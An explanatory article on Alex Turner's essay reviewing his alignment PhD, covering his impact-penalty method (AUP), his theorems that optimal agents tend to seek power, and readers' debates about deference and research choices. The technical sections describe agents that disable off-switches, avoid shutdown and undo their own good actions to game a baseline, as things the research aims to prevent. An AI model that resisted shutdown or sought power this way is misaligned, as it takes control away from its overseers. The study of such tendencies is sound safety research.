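# Alex Turner's "Looking back on my alignment PhD": its lessons and the research behind them

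## The post and the doctoral research it looks back on

In his essay *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, reviews the doctorate he had just finished at Oregon State University. His doctorate was in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. He posted the essay on July 1, 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's moderators "curated" it, meaning they emailed it to subscribers, and it was also released as a podcast recording.

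The essay has three parts. The first and by far the longest, "Mistakes", describes six mistakes. Three are social: trying to catch up with better-read thinkers, trying to look smart and hard to criticize, and deferring to people of high status. The other three are working on comfortable problems, hiding from himself how little hope he had for alignment, and treating his life as a story. Turner also describes two habits he wishes he'd had in 2018, separating observations from inferences and asking for concrete examples. The second part lists things he is proud of, and the third is a few lines on what was next.

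Turner's doctorate took six years, starting in fall 2016, but he criticizes only the last four. He says in a footnote that including the first two would make the list of mistakes far too long. He spent some of that early time on computational chemistry. That changed with a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. Turner remembers thinking he would rather be expelled than miss it, and he was determined enough to switch to an advisor who would let him work on AI safety, whatever the effect on his funding. In the acknowledgments of his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (May 2022), he thanks Alan Fern, his first advisor, for support through a "rocky first year", and Prasad Tadepalli for letting him follow his own directions before they made obvious sense. He then became a postdoc at CHAI.

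The dissertation is about how to stop an AI from causing side effects and why an AI might seek power. In the introduction, Turner estimates that unless the field changes course, there is about a 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years.

### Attainable utility preservation

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Nobody can list every possible harm in advance, so the agent may cause harms that the reward function doesn't penalize. For example, a robot that earns reward for crossing a room may kick a credit card under the fridge on the way. An impact measure is a general penalty on large side effects, meant to discourage harms the designer didn't list.

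It then needs a definition of "large". Some earlier methods measured how much the state of the world had changed, or how many states the agent could no longer reach. Turner looked instead at what the agent could still achieve. On this view, spilling paint has a large impact because it hinders the many goals that need a clean floor, and breaking a vase does because it spoils every goal involving vases. He called this method attainable utility preservation (AUP).

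The setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects reward as it goes. The designer writes down the intended reward function R, plus a set of auxiliary reward functions, which in Turner's experiments were random. For each auxiliary function the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total reward of that kind it could go on to collect if it took action a in state s and played perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

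> Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
>
> AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing, so the penalty is a fraction of what the agent could already do. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals have Q-values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and shoving a crate into a corner would change them to 10 and 1. The penalty before scaling is 5, the scale is 16, and with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.21 of reward for the shove. If the task gives a reward of 1, the agent does better by taking a slightly longer path around the crate.

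None of the auxiliary goals has to resemble what the designer really wants. The hope is that if an agent stays able to do many arbitrary things, it will also stay able to do the right thing, so people can correct it later.

The bars around the difference mean that the formula penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. A penalty on losses alone would let an agent disable its off-switch, because the agent gains ability compared with being off. The formula also compares an action with doing nothing *from now on*, which Turner calls the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent compared instead with a world in which it had never acted might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed.

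The stepwise baseline also has a flaw. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan raised an example from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door, and wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave the room wrecked, so the agent is penalized for preventing the damage. Turner had no clean fix. The formula treats wind, which the agent should counteract, the same as people's reactions to the agent's actions, which it should leave alone.

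The first tests used five gridworlds, tiny boards on which an agent steps from cell to cell. Each has one trap:

- wedging a crate into a corner
- bumping into a pacing human
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a human

With 30 random auxiliary functions, an AUP agent avoided all five. An ordinary learner with no penalty failed to avoid the first three. Changing the design caused the failures expected from the reasoning above. An agent penalized only for lost ability disabled the off-switch, and one penalized relative to never having acted put the vase back. As few as five random auxiliary functions were enough for good behavior.

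The agent that passed the off-switch test was a planner that had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, but a version that learned without a model failed at normal settings, because the shutdown came one step too late for the penalty to reflect it. In Turner's example, a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. The penalty for disabling the switch one step early is then 1. If the penalty were measured against being off, it would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate, the factor a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. At the 0.996 he used in the tests, that is 250.

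The larger tests used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward for creating or destroying cells. Green cells earn it nothing, but they form fragile patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so learning a reward function that assigns an arbitrary number to every state was infeasible.

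The workaround is the part Turner still admired in 2022. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a small network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task under the AUP penalty. The baseline was an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the task reward alone.

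| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Above PPO |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Competitive with PPO |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Below PPO |
| Build patterns, with random cell spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO |

These results are good for a method given no information about green cells, but they are uneven. A cruder agent, penalized for any change from the starting grid, did better than AUP on side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, the cruder agent usually earned no reward. Turner and his coauthors also scored the agents on the same levels used for training. To their surprise, extra auxiliary goals, which had helped in the gridworlds, did not bring the same benefit here.

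Turner told AXRP that when he wrote the first AUP paper in 2019, he had only an intuition for why protecting one meaningless goal should also protect the goals people care about. The intuition was that abilities tend to go together. For example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one can do most things better. He began the work on power to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so.

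### The power-seeking theorems

A related but older idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that some actions, such as gathering resources or staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would tend to take them whatever its goal. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued this in prose, and skeptics replied that they were projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

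They took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and goals to be reward functions. For a state s and discount rate γ, they defined

> POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, the maximum discounted reward an agent could collect starting there. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

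In a small example, an agent has two moves. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other leads to a hub, from which it must move to one of three end states and stay there for good. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

In the shutdown state the agent collects the same reward r at every step, for a total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2, so POWER in the shutdown state is 1/2. At the hub the same arithmetic leaves m, the largest of the three end-state rewards, because a perfect agent goes to the best one. The largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so POWER at the hub is 3/4.

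POWER measures how well placed the agent is; which move is optimal is a separate question. If h is the reward at the hub itself, going there is optimal when (1 − γ)h + γm is greater than r. Since r is uniform, the probability of this is the average of the left-hand side, 1/2 + γ/4. If only the next step counts (γ = 0), the two moves are equally likely to be optimal. With γ at 0.99, going to the hub is optimal for close to 75% of reward functions.

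That figure depends on drawing rewards at random, and an AI's reward function isn't chosen that way, so Turner and colleagues counted differently. Any four distinct numbers can be assigned as rewards to the shutdown state and the three end states in 24 ways. When γ is so close to 1 that the hub's own reward stops mattering, shutdown is optimal in the six where it gets the largest number, and the hub is optimal in the other eighteen. In the paper, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states, whichever reward function one starts with.

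Their theorems extend the argument to any environment with the right symmetry, which roughly means that the options down one path include a copy of the options down another. In such environments, agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger set of final outcomes. They tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single dead end. In Pac-Man, when a ghost is on the left and thousands of possible futures lie in other directions, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

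The proofs are sound, but they cover only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and policies (rules for choosing actions) that are exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies in complicated settings are rarely optimal, and that they had no formal account of when an agent with more POWER takes power away from anyone else. The most important limitation is that the theorem only counts reward functions. A designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can put a high reward there, and the theorem shows only that such reward functions are in the minority. Whether real designers would end up with one of them depends on people and training methods, and Turner and colleagues only guess that good ones may be hard to specify.

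### Dropping the perfect agent

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality, which was the one most open to doubt. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. They called it retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every setting that makes it choose from A has rearrangements that make it choose from B. If each of those settings has n such rearrangements, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. In the example above, n is 3, and eighteen settings favor B while six favor A. The earlier paper had shown only that at least as many settings favor the larger set as the smaller one.

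Perfect maximizers meet this condition, and so do much cruder procedures. One of the paper's examples takes a setting from 1 to 6 and steers Pac-Man into the ghost only when the setting is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks a final outcome at random. A procedure that always chooses death does not qualify. This breadth is impressive, but it makes the term "power-seeking" less meaningful. The random picker has no goals, and it survives more often only because there are more ways to survive.

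To discuss agents that learn, Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and rewards are very rare. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't send it anywhere else. If another algorithm could explore three more rooms, it could choose between a key in the first room and a sword in the others. If it stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values would make it leave to get the sword.

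From this they conjecture that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a method's usefulness comes from being able to point an agent at many different tasks. They describe the agents of the time (2022) as harmless because those agents could not learn the complicated behavior needed to resist shutdown. They label parts of this as speculation, and the Montezuma argument is only semi-formal. They also list cases where the results give no cause for concern, starting with an AI that is aligned. In a footnote, they admit to using "reward function" loosely, since a trained agent need not pursue its reward. Turner later pressed this objection much harder.

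In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner said he was proud of several parts of this work. He thought his dissertation was beautiful, and had hired a professional to help with it. He called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with general ability at or above human level), but was still delighted that one random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated world. He said he started out bad at writing academic papers, and he finished with two spotlights, a distinction for selected papers, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. These were for the SafeLife paper in 2020 and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* in 2021. In 2019 he had also felt that instrumental convergence should be provable, without knowing how, and by 2022 he had proofs. Even so, he wished he had dropped both lines of research much sooner.

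## The social mistakes: catching up, seeming defensible and deferring

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner attributes his first three mistakes to social dynamics, which he says distracted him from his "core mission". By summer 2021 he had noticed that he was trying to catch up with other thinkers. He noticed the other two mistakes in spring 2022, as he was finishing his dissertation.

### Catching up

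Turner wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who all knew a lot about many subjects, such as general relativity, thermodynamics and information theory. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and was one of the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, and Shlegeris is an AI safety researcher. To catch up, Turner studied analysis, geometry and topology. He was curious about the answers, but he also felt he would be "in the red" until he knew as much as they did.

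The debt was also a comfort, because a list of prerequisites told him what to do next and he would have felt adrift without one. He later decided that he needed skill at weighing evidence and choosing where to look next in an unfamiliar area, instead of the prerequisites he had been collecting. Nobody has laid out a course of study for those skills. Exercises exist, for instance in calibration (matching one's confidence to how often one is right), but he found they weren't enough. His remedy is to try to improve anyway, without a syllabus. He thinks he could have stopped the habit in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself.

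He is vague about how this harmed him. He names no project that suffered, and later in the essay he lists learning a lot of math among the things he is proud of. One reader replied that his studying seemed sound even if the motive might have been poor, since broad knowledge is useful in research. Turner agreed that his actions hadn't been wrong, but he was bothered by his reasons because he thought acting on a reason makes it stronger. By his account, he learned math because he wanted to be like Yudkowsky, and people on LessWrong praised him. The praise felt good, which reinforced the thoughts that had led up to it, including the wish to be like Yudkowsky. He thought a similar process had made him care more about respect and less about solving alignment.

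Turner took this theory from his own field, reinforcement learning, and he offers no test of it. If praise reinforces every thought that came before it, it should have reinforced his curiosity about math too. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why a student who learns topology to win respect may keep studying it long after it stops being useful, as long as the respect continues.

Another reader asked whether it was wrong to want to catch up with the better thinkers on the site. Turner said it depended on the feeling behind it. He thought excitement about gaining a skill that others have was probably fine, but he would try to get rid of feeling "like dirt" for lacking it. He also suggested that the reader just start contributing and see what happened.

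One of the three people Turner had tried to match, apparently Shlegeris, wrote that he felt "kind of bad" about some of his own actions here. He had studied science largely because he found it exciting, and he enjoys using it for analogies, but he guessed that an hour of applied math or computer science would have helped his research more than an hour of science. Christiano knew less science than he did but much more computer science, and had usually learned the point of his analogies directly from math. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had told him that knowing a lot of physics hadn't helped much. He advised young people to favor relevant subjects but spend some time on whatever excites them most, because people learn faster that way. He didn't want anyone to study random science for fear of being judged.

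So some of the breadth that had intimidated Turner was closer to a hobby than a qualification. The comment counts less against what Turner studied, which was mostly math.

### Seeming smart and defensible

When Turner came to alignment, he didn't know what to work on and felt insecure about his credentials, so he decided to become respected first. This was reasonable at the time, because other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. But he kept seeking respect after it had stopped serving that purpose. He worried about upvotes and about winning arguments, and he dreaded that someone would find a careless step in one of his posts and use it to discredit the whole post.

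He changed his mind when he suddenly felt in his gut, as he says he had once before, that AI really could kill everyone. Compared with that, a bad comment thread didn't matter much. His example of the new attitude is a decision he made a few months before the essay. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, had brought him what Pope called a new paradigm, which started from the question of why neuroscientists don't hijack their own brains' reward systems. After a few days, Turner noticed that he intuitively expected Pope to be broadly right but wasn't letting himself think so, because believing that alignment could be solved felt insufficiently skeptical.

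He dealt with this by becoming more optimistic at once. The reasoning comes from probability theory: a person's probability for a claim today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, after seeing more evidence. Suppose someone gives a theory a 2% chance. They expect that after a week's study they will give it either 8% or 2%, and they think these outcomes equally likely. Then their probability now should be

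> ½ × 8% + ½ × 2% = 5%

If they stay at 2%, they expect evidence in the theory's favor but refuse to count it. However, the rule works only if the later opinion will come from good reasoning about evidence. Someone who expects to warm to a theory because they will spend the week with its enthusiastic inventor shouldn't update in advance. Turner thought his reluctance was the bias and his gut feeling was the better judge. He may have been right, but it is hard to check this about oneself.

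He thought there was about a 5% chance that Pope's line of thinking was a direct and fairly short path to solving alignment, so he expected, with about 95% probability, to look a little silly if he promoted it. He decided that, on any calculation of benefits and harms, he should still risk some of his reputation to get more people to look at it quickly.

Turner gives no figures apart from the two percentages, but it is easy to fill in some others. Let looking silly cost 1 unit, and let B be the benefit of early publicity if the theory is right. The gamble pays when

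> 0.05 × B > 0.95 × 1, or B > 19

Suppose that solving alignment is worth a million units, and that early publicity would raise by one percentage point the chance that a correct theory is ready in time. B is then 10,000, so the expected gain is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 units, and the expected loss is 0.95 units.

The gain looks overwhelming almost entirely because the stakes are so large. With the same figures, a theory with a 0.05% chance of being right would still bring an expected gain of 5 units against a loss of about 1. By this calculation, almost any long shot would be worth publicizing, so it can't help anyone choose between them. It also leaves out losses to other people. If the publicity drew 100 researchers away from better work, at a loss of 10 units each, a wrong theory would waste 1,000 units. The expected loss would then be 950 units, more than the expected gain. So Turner's "any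 calculation" goes too far. His decision needs three further assumptions: that early attention would speed the theory up, that readers would drop it quickly if it failed, and that a rough first version wouldn't put people off a better one later.

The alternative, however, was to wait. Turner says his old self would have told him to work out the missing parts first, so that he could explain the theory better and avoid taking a risky position. He calls this "cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism". A clearly labeled 5% bet seems better for everyone than months of private polishing, because readers can see the odds and decide how much time to spend on it.

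Turner wrote that he still got anxious when he disagreed with people he respected. When he felt the urge to defend himself a little more, part of him would ask whether he was ever going to let it think, and he liked that part of himself a lot.

### Deferring to high-status people

Turner's third habit was deferring to high-status people. When one of their comments confused him, he skimmed over the confusing part, assuming that he had misread it. He would have said that too much intellectual modesty is unproductive, but he never had the thought that a particular respected person's claim seemed obviously wrong. His remedy is to let himself have such thoughts and then check them.

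His example is about Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who trained dogs to salivate at signals such as sounds. A week before posting the essay, Turner read a description of this work that said dogs don't have to learn to salivate when they see food, because the reflex is "hard-wired". He thought this couldn't be right, because a dog's genes would have to build a detector for the sight of food into its brain.

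After about eight minutes of searching, he found a passage from Pavlov's lectures. A Dr. Zitovich had taken several young puppies from their mother and fed them only milk for a long time. When they were a few months old, he made surgical openings in their salivary ducts to measure their saliva. He then showed them bread and meat, and they did not salivate.

Turner took this as proof that the description was wrong. A commenter wasn't so sure. Their new puppy had taken a while to work out that kibble was food, and the puppies raised on milk may likewise not have recognized bread and meat as food. A dog could be born to salivate at whatever it recognizes as food and still have to learn which things are food. To rule that out, an experimenter would need to test whether dogs that already know something is food salivate at it straight away or have to learn to.

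Turner replied that this built-in link was also implausible. A neuron represents food only because of how it connects to the rest of the dog's mind, and those connections form through learning, so the genes can't specify that neuron in advance. But they could build in a predictor of salivation, which can learn from whether the dog actually salivated, because the dog's body always supplies that signal.

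His reply is an interesting argument about brains, but it offers no evidence about dogs. Zitovich's work with puppies showed that the sight of bread or meat isn't enough to make an inexperienced dog salivate. This refutes the description as Turner read it, but not the commenter's version. Another reader pointed out that the description said only that Pavlov had *started* from this idea. The response was that Pavlov probably knew better, and that careless modern retellings were to blame. An adult dog already salivates at food when the experiment begins, so the experimenter doesn't have to train that response, which makes it easy to mistake for an inborn one.

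The story is weak evidence for trusting one's own doubts, since Turner chose it because the doubt turned out to be right. He doesn't say how often he has thought a claim was nonsense and been wrong. Still, checking took only eight minutes, so a doubt doesn't have to be right very often to be worth checking. Turner also asked his readers if they would notice a misleading claim in the essay, and the puppy's owner had done what he asked. When another commenter hesitated to speculate about the weaknesses of AUP, Turner told them to go ahead, "don't defer to me", and mark what they were unsure of.

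### Normal stages of a PhD

Some time after the essay appeared, one reader argued in a comment that Turner was being too hard on himself. The reader saw the social mistakes as ordinary and mostly good ways of getting through a PhD. In the reader's view, Turner noticed them near the end because that is when a student becomes an independent researcher, a change that is hard to speed up.

The commenter went through them one by one. Rationality may not be a "bag of facts", but alignment is a subject, and after years of work it should have some facts that newcomers ought to learn. Well-known researchers probably know them, so trying to catch up with those researchers is a decent way to learn them. Wanting to impress the teacher works well at the start. Credibility is also worth having, and the commenter considered the Pope episode a success because Turner had earned respect by being careful and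 then used some of it to support an idea that deserved a hearing. The commenter was also impressed that Turner took only a few days to see the idea's promise.

On deference, the commenter reasoned that a confused reader has either misunderstood or found a real error, and that experience changes the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 difficult passages contain a real error, that a beginner misreads another 40, and that both leave the reader confused. Only 5 of the beginner's 45 confusions, or one in nine, come from a real error. For an experienced reader who misreads only 5, half do. The beginner should therefore defer more than the expert, and both should defer less as they learn. The commenter worried that students would read the essay as advice not to try to catch up, be defensible or defer even at the start, which would be bad advice.

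This is the best objection to the essay's social lessons, and it is right as a warning to beginners. It also fits the timing, since the commenter thought that finishing a degree with good job prospects makes it easier to question authority, and Turner was close to that point by spring 2022. Turner credits other things, including meeting Pope, but his memory alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

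The objection is weaker against what Turner says he did. A one-in-nine chance of having found an error is a good reason for beginners to suspect themselves first, but it doesn't justify skipping the confusing part, because they will usually learn something by working it out, even when the expert was right. The same goes for defensibility. Careful arguments earn credibility, but Turner also suppressed his own opinion of Pope's theory, which helped nobody.

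### Status in a small field

Pope supported Turner in a comment on the essay, writing that the status of long-standing alignment researchers on LessWrong pushes others to imitate and impress them. People learn to think in these researchers' terms and to make their work defensible in those terms, which he said makes it harder to have original ideas and to explain them. One of his bigger improvements was realizing that such researchers can be wrong in large ways that seemed obvious to him.

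Pope described two bad reactions to spotting a simple mistake by someone of higher status. One is to assume the person is right. The other is to decide that the mistake must be more complicated than it looks, because calling it simple would be insulting. Both leave the error uncorrected. Pope was hardly neutral, since he had an unorthodox theory to promote, and mistaken people also find the experts' errors obvious. But another commenter, who had also worked on impact measures, called these social failures "all too common" and had often felt held back by them.

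Yudkowsky also praised the essay. He wrote that Turner seemed to have made "some progress in the Way" and congratulated him on acquiring "that much more dignity", which in this community means acting in ways that improve humanity's chances of survival. Turner thanked him and credited part of his sudden improvement that spring to reading Yudkowsky's serial fiction. One reader knew what "dignity" meant here but still objected that "the cult vibe is strong with this remark" and thought Yudkowsky's sentence suggested unhealthy social dynamics.

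In a similar argument further down, an admirer of the essay wrote that Turner's honesty about deference was the kind of mindset Yudkowsky was looking for. Olivier Faure found this aggravating. He thought Yudkowsky deserved a lot of respect, but that thinking for oneself should start with not taking Yudkowsky's view of his own importance at face value. This is a fair point, since someone who becomes independent because Yudkowsky values independence is still largely deferring to him.

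Turner became more critical of the community. In a 2023 feedback thread, *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, he wrote that he mostly felt bad about the site, slightly dreaded logging on and saw a lot of groupthink, though he thought this had improved. He worried that he might lose goodwill with the moderators by saying so. He suspected that "taking ideas seriously" had often meant changing one's life to suit the goals of powerful people in the community, when it should have meant betting on one's own unusual beliefs. Others in the thread called LessWrong their favorite website, and one named Turner as someone they valued for speaking up against the groupthink.

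Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, described a more consequential kind of deference in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" kept alignment researchers, including himself, from openly challenging the leaders of AI companies, even as work done in the name of safety helped those companies advance. When he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticize the companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, he thinks because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Turner wrote mainly about how such fears harmed his own thinking, whereas Ngo's concern is that they kept a whole field from holding powerful people to account.

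## Choosing comfortable problems and hiding doubts

Turner's other three mistakes had less to do with what people thought of him. He writes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that in spring 2022, around the time Quintin Pope brought him a new theory, he noticed that he was choosing comfortable problems and hiding his pessimism. He had probably noticed in 2021 that he was treating his life as a story.

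### Comfortable problems

In a 2019 conversation at UC Berkeley, Daniel Filan suggested that Turner put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Roughly, this means tracing how people could get from today's methods to a powerful AI that does what they intend, and marking each place where the plan could fail.

Turner found the idea uncomfortable. He expected to get stuck on where to put things in the diagram, such as the problems of embedded agency, which arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. He thought it more sensible to keep reading papers and let his views improve naturally. In 2022 he called this "a rationalization, plain and simple". He argues that nobody ever feels ready to put all the pieces together, and that until someone solves alignment, anyone who finds the exercise completely comfortable is deluded.

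So he kept proving theorems, and later put the total for his thesis at 281. He considers it a mistake to have picked problems with clear boundaries because finishing them felt good, "whether or not those theorems were useful", though he doesn't call formal work worthless. He also wishes he had dropped this research sooner, but that judgment depends on what the work was worth and what he would have done instead.

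Turner had a better reason than comfort for carrying on. About two years before he finished, he wrote that he saw no good story for how impact measures would work on AGI, but that he valued the research as "deconfusion", meaning it helped people think about a subject without talking nonsense. The research kept surprising him, for instance with the SafeLife results and the proofs about instrumental convergence. He added that understanding power-seeking was on the edge of being both publishable and useful in the long term. A PhD student needs publications, and a rough diagram of the whole alignment problem would have been hard to publish.

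John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most researchers in the field similarly work on what is easy, partly because easy problems bring quick results, which attract funding and newcomers. Turner blames his own habits and thinks he should simply have done the exercise, while Wentworth puts more weight on the rewards for quick results and on a shortage of technical skill, and wanted to recruit people with the abilities of a physics postdoc. A shortage of skill doesn't explain Turner's case well, since he had plenty of mathematical skill and used it to keep working on problems he found comfortable.

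### The value of the power-seeking work

One commenter, apparently Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher behind the open door and wind example, asked Turner why he wished he had stopped studying power-seeking sooner. She agreed that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment, apart from deconfusion, and had moved on from them herself, but understanding power-seeking better still seemed valuable to her.

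Turner replied that the work was more useful than nothing. He asked her to imagine someone looking back after alignment had been solved and writing that it might not have happened without TurnTrout's work on power-seeking. He didn't think this sounded realistic. In an edit, he warned that this test isn't always valid, because it can easily belittle a line of research, but he thought it was fair here.

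Krakovna found the imagined history plausible because she thought researchers might build on Turner's definitions to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or seek it only within some safe set of options. She also valued the work as a way to persuade machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard, which could help them agree not to build AGI. She had often referred colleagues at DeepMind, especially those working on reinforcement learning, to the first power-seeking paper. For them, a formal paper from NeurIPS was a much better reference than "Basic AI Drives", an older essay that makes the argument in prose.

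Turner's test is too strict. Suppose that fifty pieces of research each add half a percentage point to the chance of solving alignment. Together they add 25 points, but nobody would say that alignment would have failed if any single piece had been missing. To show that he should have stopped sooner, Turner would need to compare the theorems with his next-best option. In 2019 that was whatever Filan's diagram would have led him to, and nobody knows what that was. It couldn't have been Pope's theory, because Turner first heard about that in 2022.

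Krakovna's hope for safer designs was still unfulfilled. She later extended Turner's theory of power-seeking, using his definitions in a post to argue that trained agents are likely to seek power, but this didn't produce a design. She also told Turner that she hadn't understood the theory until he wrote a paper about it, which is a good argument for finishing well-defined work, even when it is pleasant.

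Her argument about persuasion is better supported, because she had seen the paper used to persuade people. But a formal paper can win over skeptics and still give them the wrong picture of the danger. Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, a critic on LessWrong argued that people probably shouldn't use it for outreach, and especially shouldn't cite it as formal proof of a core alignment argument. When Turner finally posted about his follow-up paper with Tadepalli, he explained that whenever he had imagined sharing it, he felt it would "just make it worse", because he had come to think the usual worries about AIs maximizing utility were subtly misguided.

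### Pessimism he hadn't admitted

Pope's theory made Turner more hopeful about alignment, because he felt he now understood the problem better, including how people come to have their values. But he also noticed that he felt worse about the older approaches. He named AUP and three others:

- iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people use AI assistants to help train a stronger AI
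- recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which AI assistants help people judge a stronger AI's work
- eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it really knows

He added "anything else with a three-letter acronym".

This was odd, because his new understanding didn't seem to give him any specific objection to them. He suspected that he hadn't wanted to admit how confused he was about alignment, and so clung to the thought that one of these approaches could work. Once he had a different reason for hope, he felt safe admitting that he had little hope for the others. If so, he wrote, he had been "seriously deluding" himself, and he wasn't sure he had fixed the general error.

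In the comments he stood by this but added a second explanation. He had come to distrust the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which underlies much of the field's thinking. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective instead of something else that scored well in training. Suppose a designer wants a robot to tidy a room without breaking anything valuable. If the designer forgets to penalize broken lamps, outer alignment has failed. Inner alignment fails if the reward is right but the robot learns to protect only blue things because every valuable object in training was blue.

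"Get the AI to care about a robust outer objective" used to seem like a short, clear sentence to Turner. In his new way of thinking, such sentences became long and confused. He was sad that he hadn't managed to convey this to many existing researchers.

The second explanation changes the lesson. If Turner had sensed that the older approaches relied on a muddled distinction, he had an objection to them that he hadn't put into words. Or he may have rated them lower only because he was excited about a rival approach. Finding a better approach makes people less likely to use the older ones, but it doesn't make the older ones less likely to work. Turner can't tell these explanations apart by remembering how he felt.

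The story of hidden despair fits AUP worst, because he had been voicing doubts about it for years. On AXRP in 2021, he said he was no longer very excited about using it to get good results from an AGI with an imperfect goal. He imagined an AGI with a knob that controls how much impact it may have. Even if the knob worked, companies would compete by turning it up a little further, and with many of them deciding independently, he expected someone to turn it too far. As an illustration, if each of 20 companies had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is

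> 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

He also said that AUP didn't address inner alignment, and that maximizing an objective seemed the wrong way to think about a safe AI. He thought that almost any objective would lead a powerful maximizer to catastrophe. So he had publicly admitted his doubts about AUP well before spring 2022, but he may not have faced the fact that he had nothing else to believe in.

### Is AUP pointless?

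When readers asked why Turner had called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment", he gave three off-the-cuff reasons. The deepest is that AUP is only a way of writing a reward function. To get an AI that reliably avoids breaking vases, and doesn't later start breaking them, designers need to know how rewards in training produce lasting ways of thinking. Anyone who knew that could probably do something more exciting than limit an AI's impact, and would already have solved much of alignment.

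Turner also wanted an AI that could do something really important, perhaps a "pivotal act". On LessWrong this usually means a decisive step that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example was melting GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Turner had a different, private idea of the smallest such act, but an AI penalized for large impacts would be badly suited to any pivotal act.

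His last reason was that impact measures would probably make an AI much less competitive. His experiments don't show this, since AUP earned more reward than the ordinary agent on two of the four SafeLife tasks. But an agent can build patterns in a game without changing much else. Curing a common disease would change what many people can do, and a general impact penalty might count that against the AI.

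One commenter, who had written favorably about AUP in earlier papers, disagreed with the verdict. They could see real cases in which adding an AUP penalty would make an AI, even an AGI, more aligned. AUP didn't solve every problem, but "that hardly makes it a pointless tool". They guessed that Turner had come to see pivotal acts as the solution to alignment, which would explain why AUP looked more pointless to him than to them.

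This is a good answer to the demand for a pivotal act, since many useful AIs will never need to perform one. Matthew Barnett's *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* had already listed more modest uses, none of which requires AUP to solve alignment alone. An impact measure could guard against mistakes in an AI's goal, make it safer to test an AI that might be dangerous, or limit the influence of early AIs built for narrow tasks. The fourth use was deconfusion, which Turner had found the most exciting.

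The commenter didn't answer Turner's point about training, but that point applies to every reward function, with or without AUP. It shows that a penalty isn't enough, but few people had claimed it was. "Pointless" was too strong, because an AI trained with a penalty might still be safer than the same AI trained without one.

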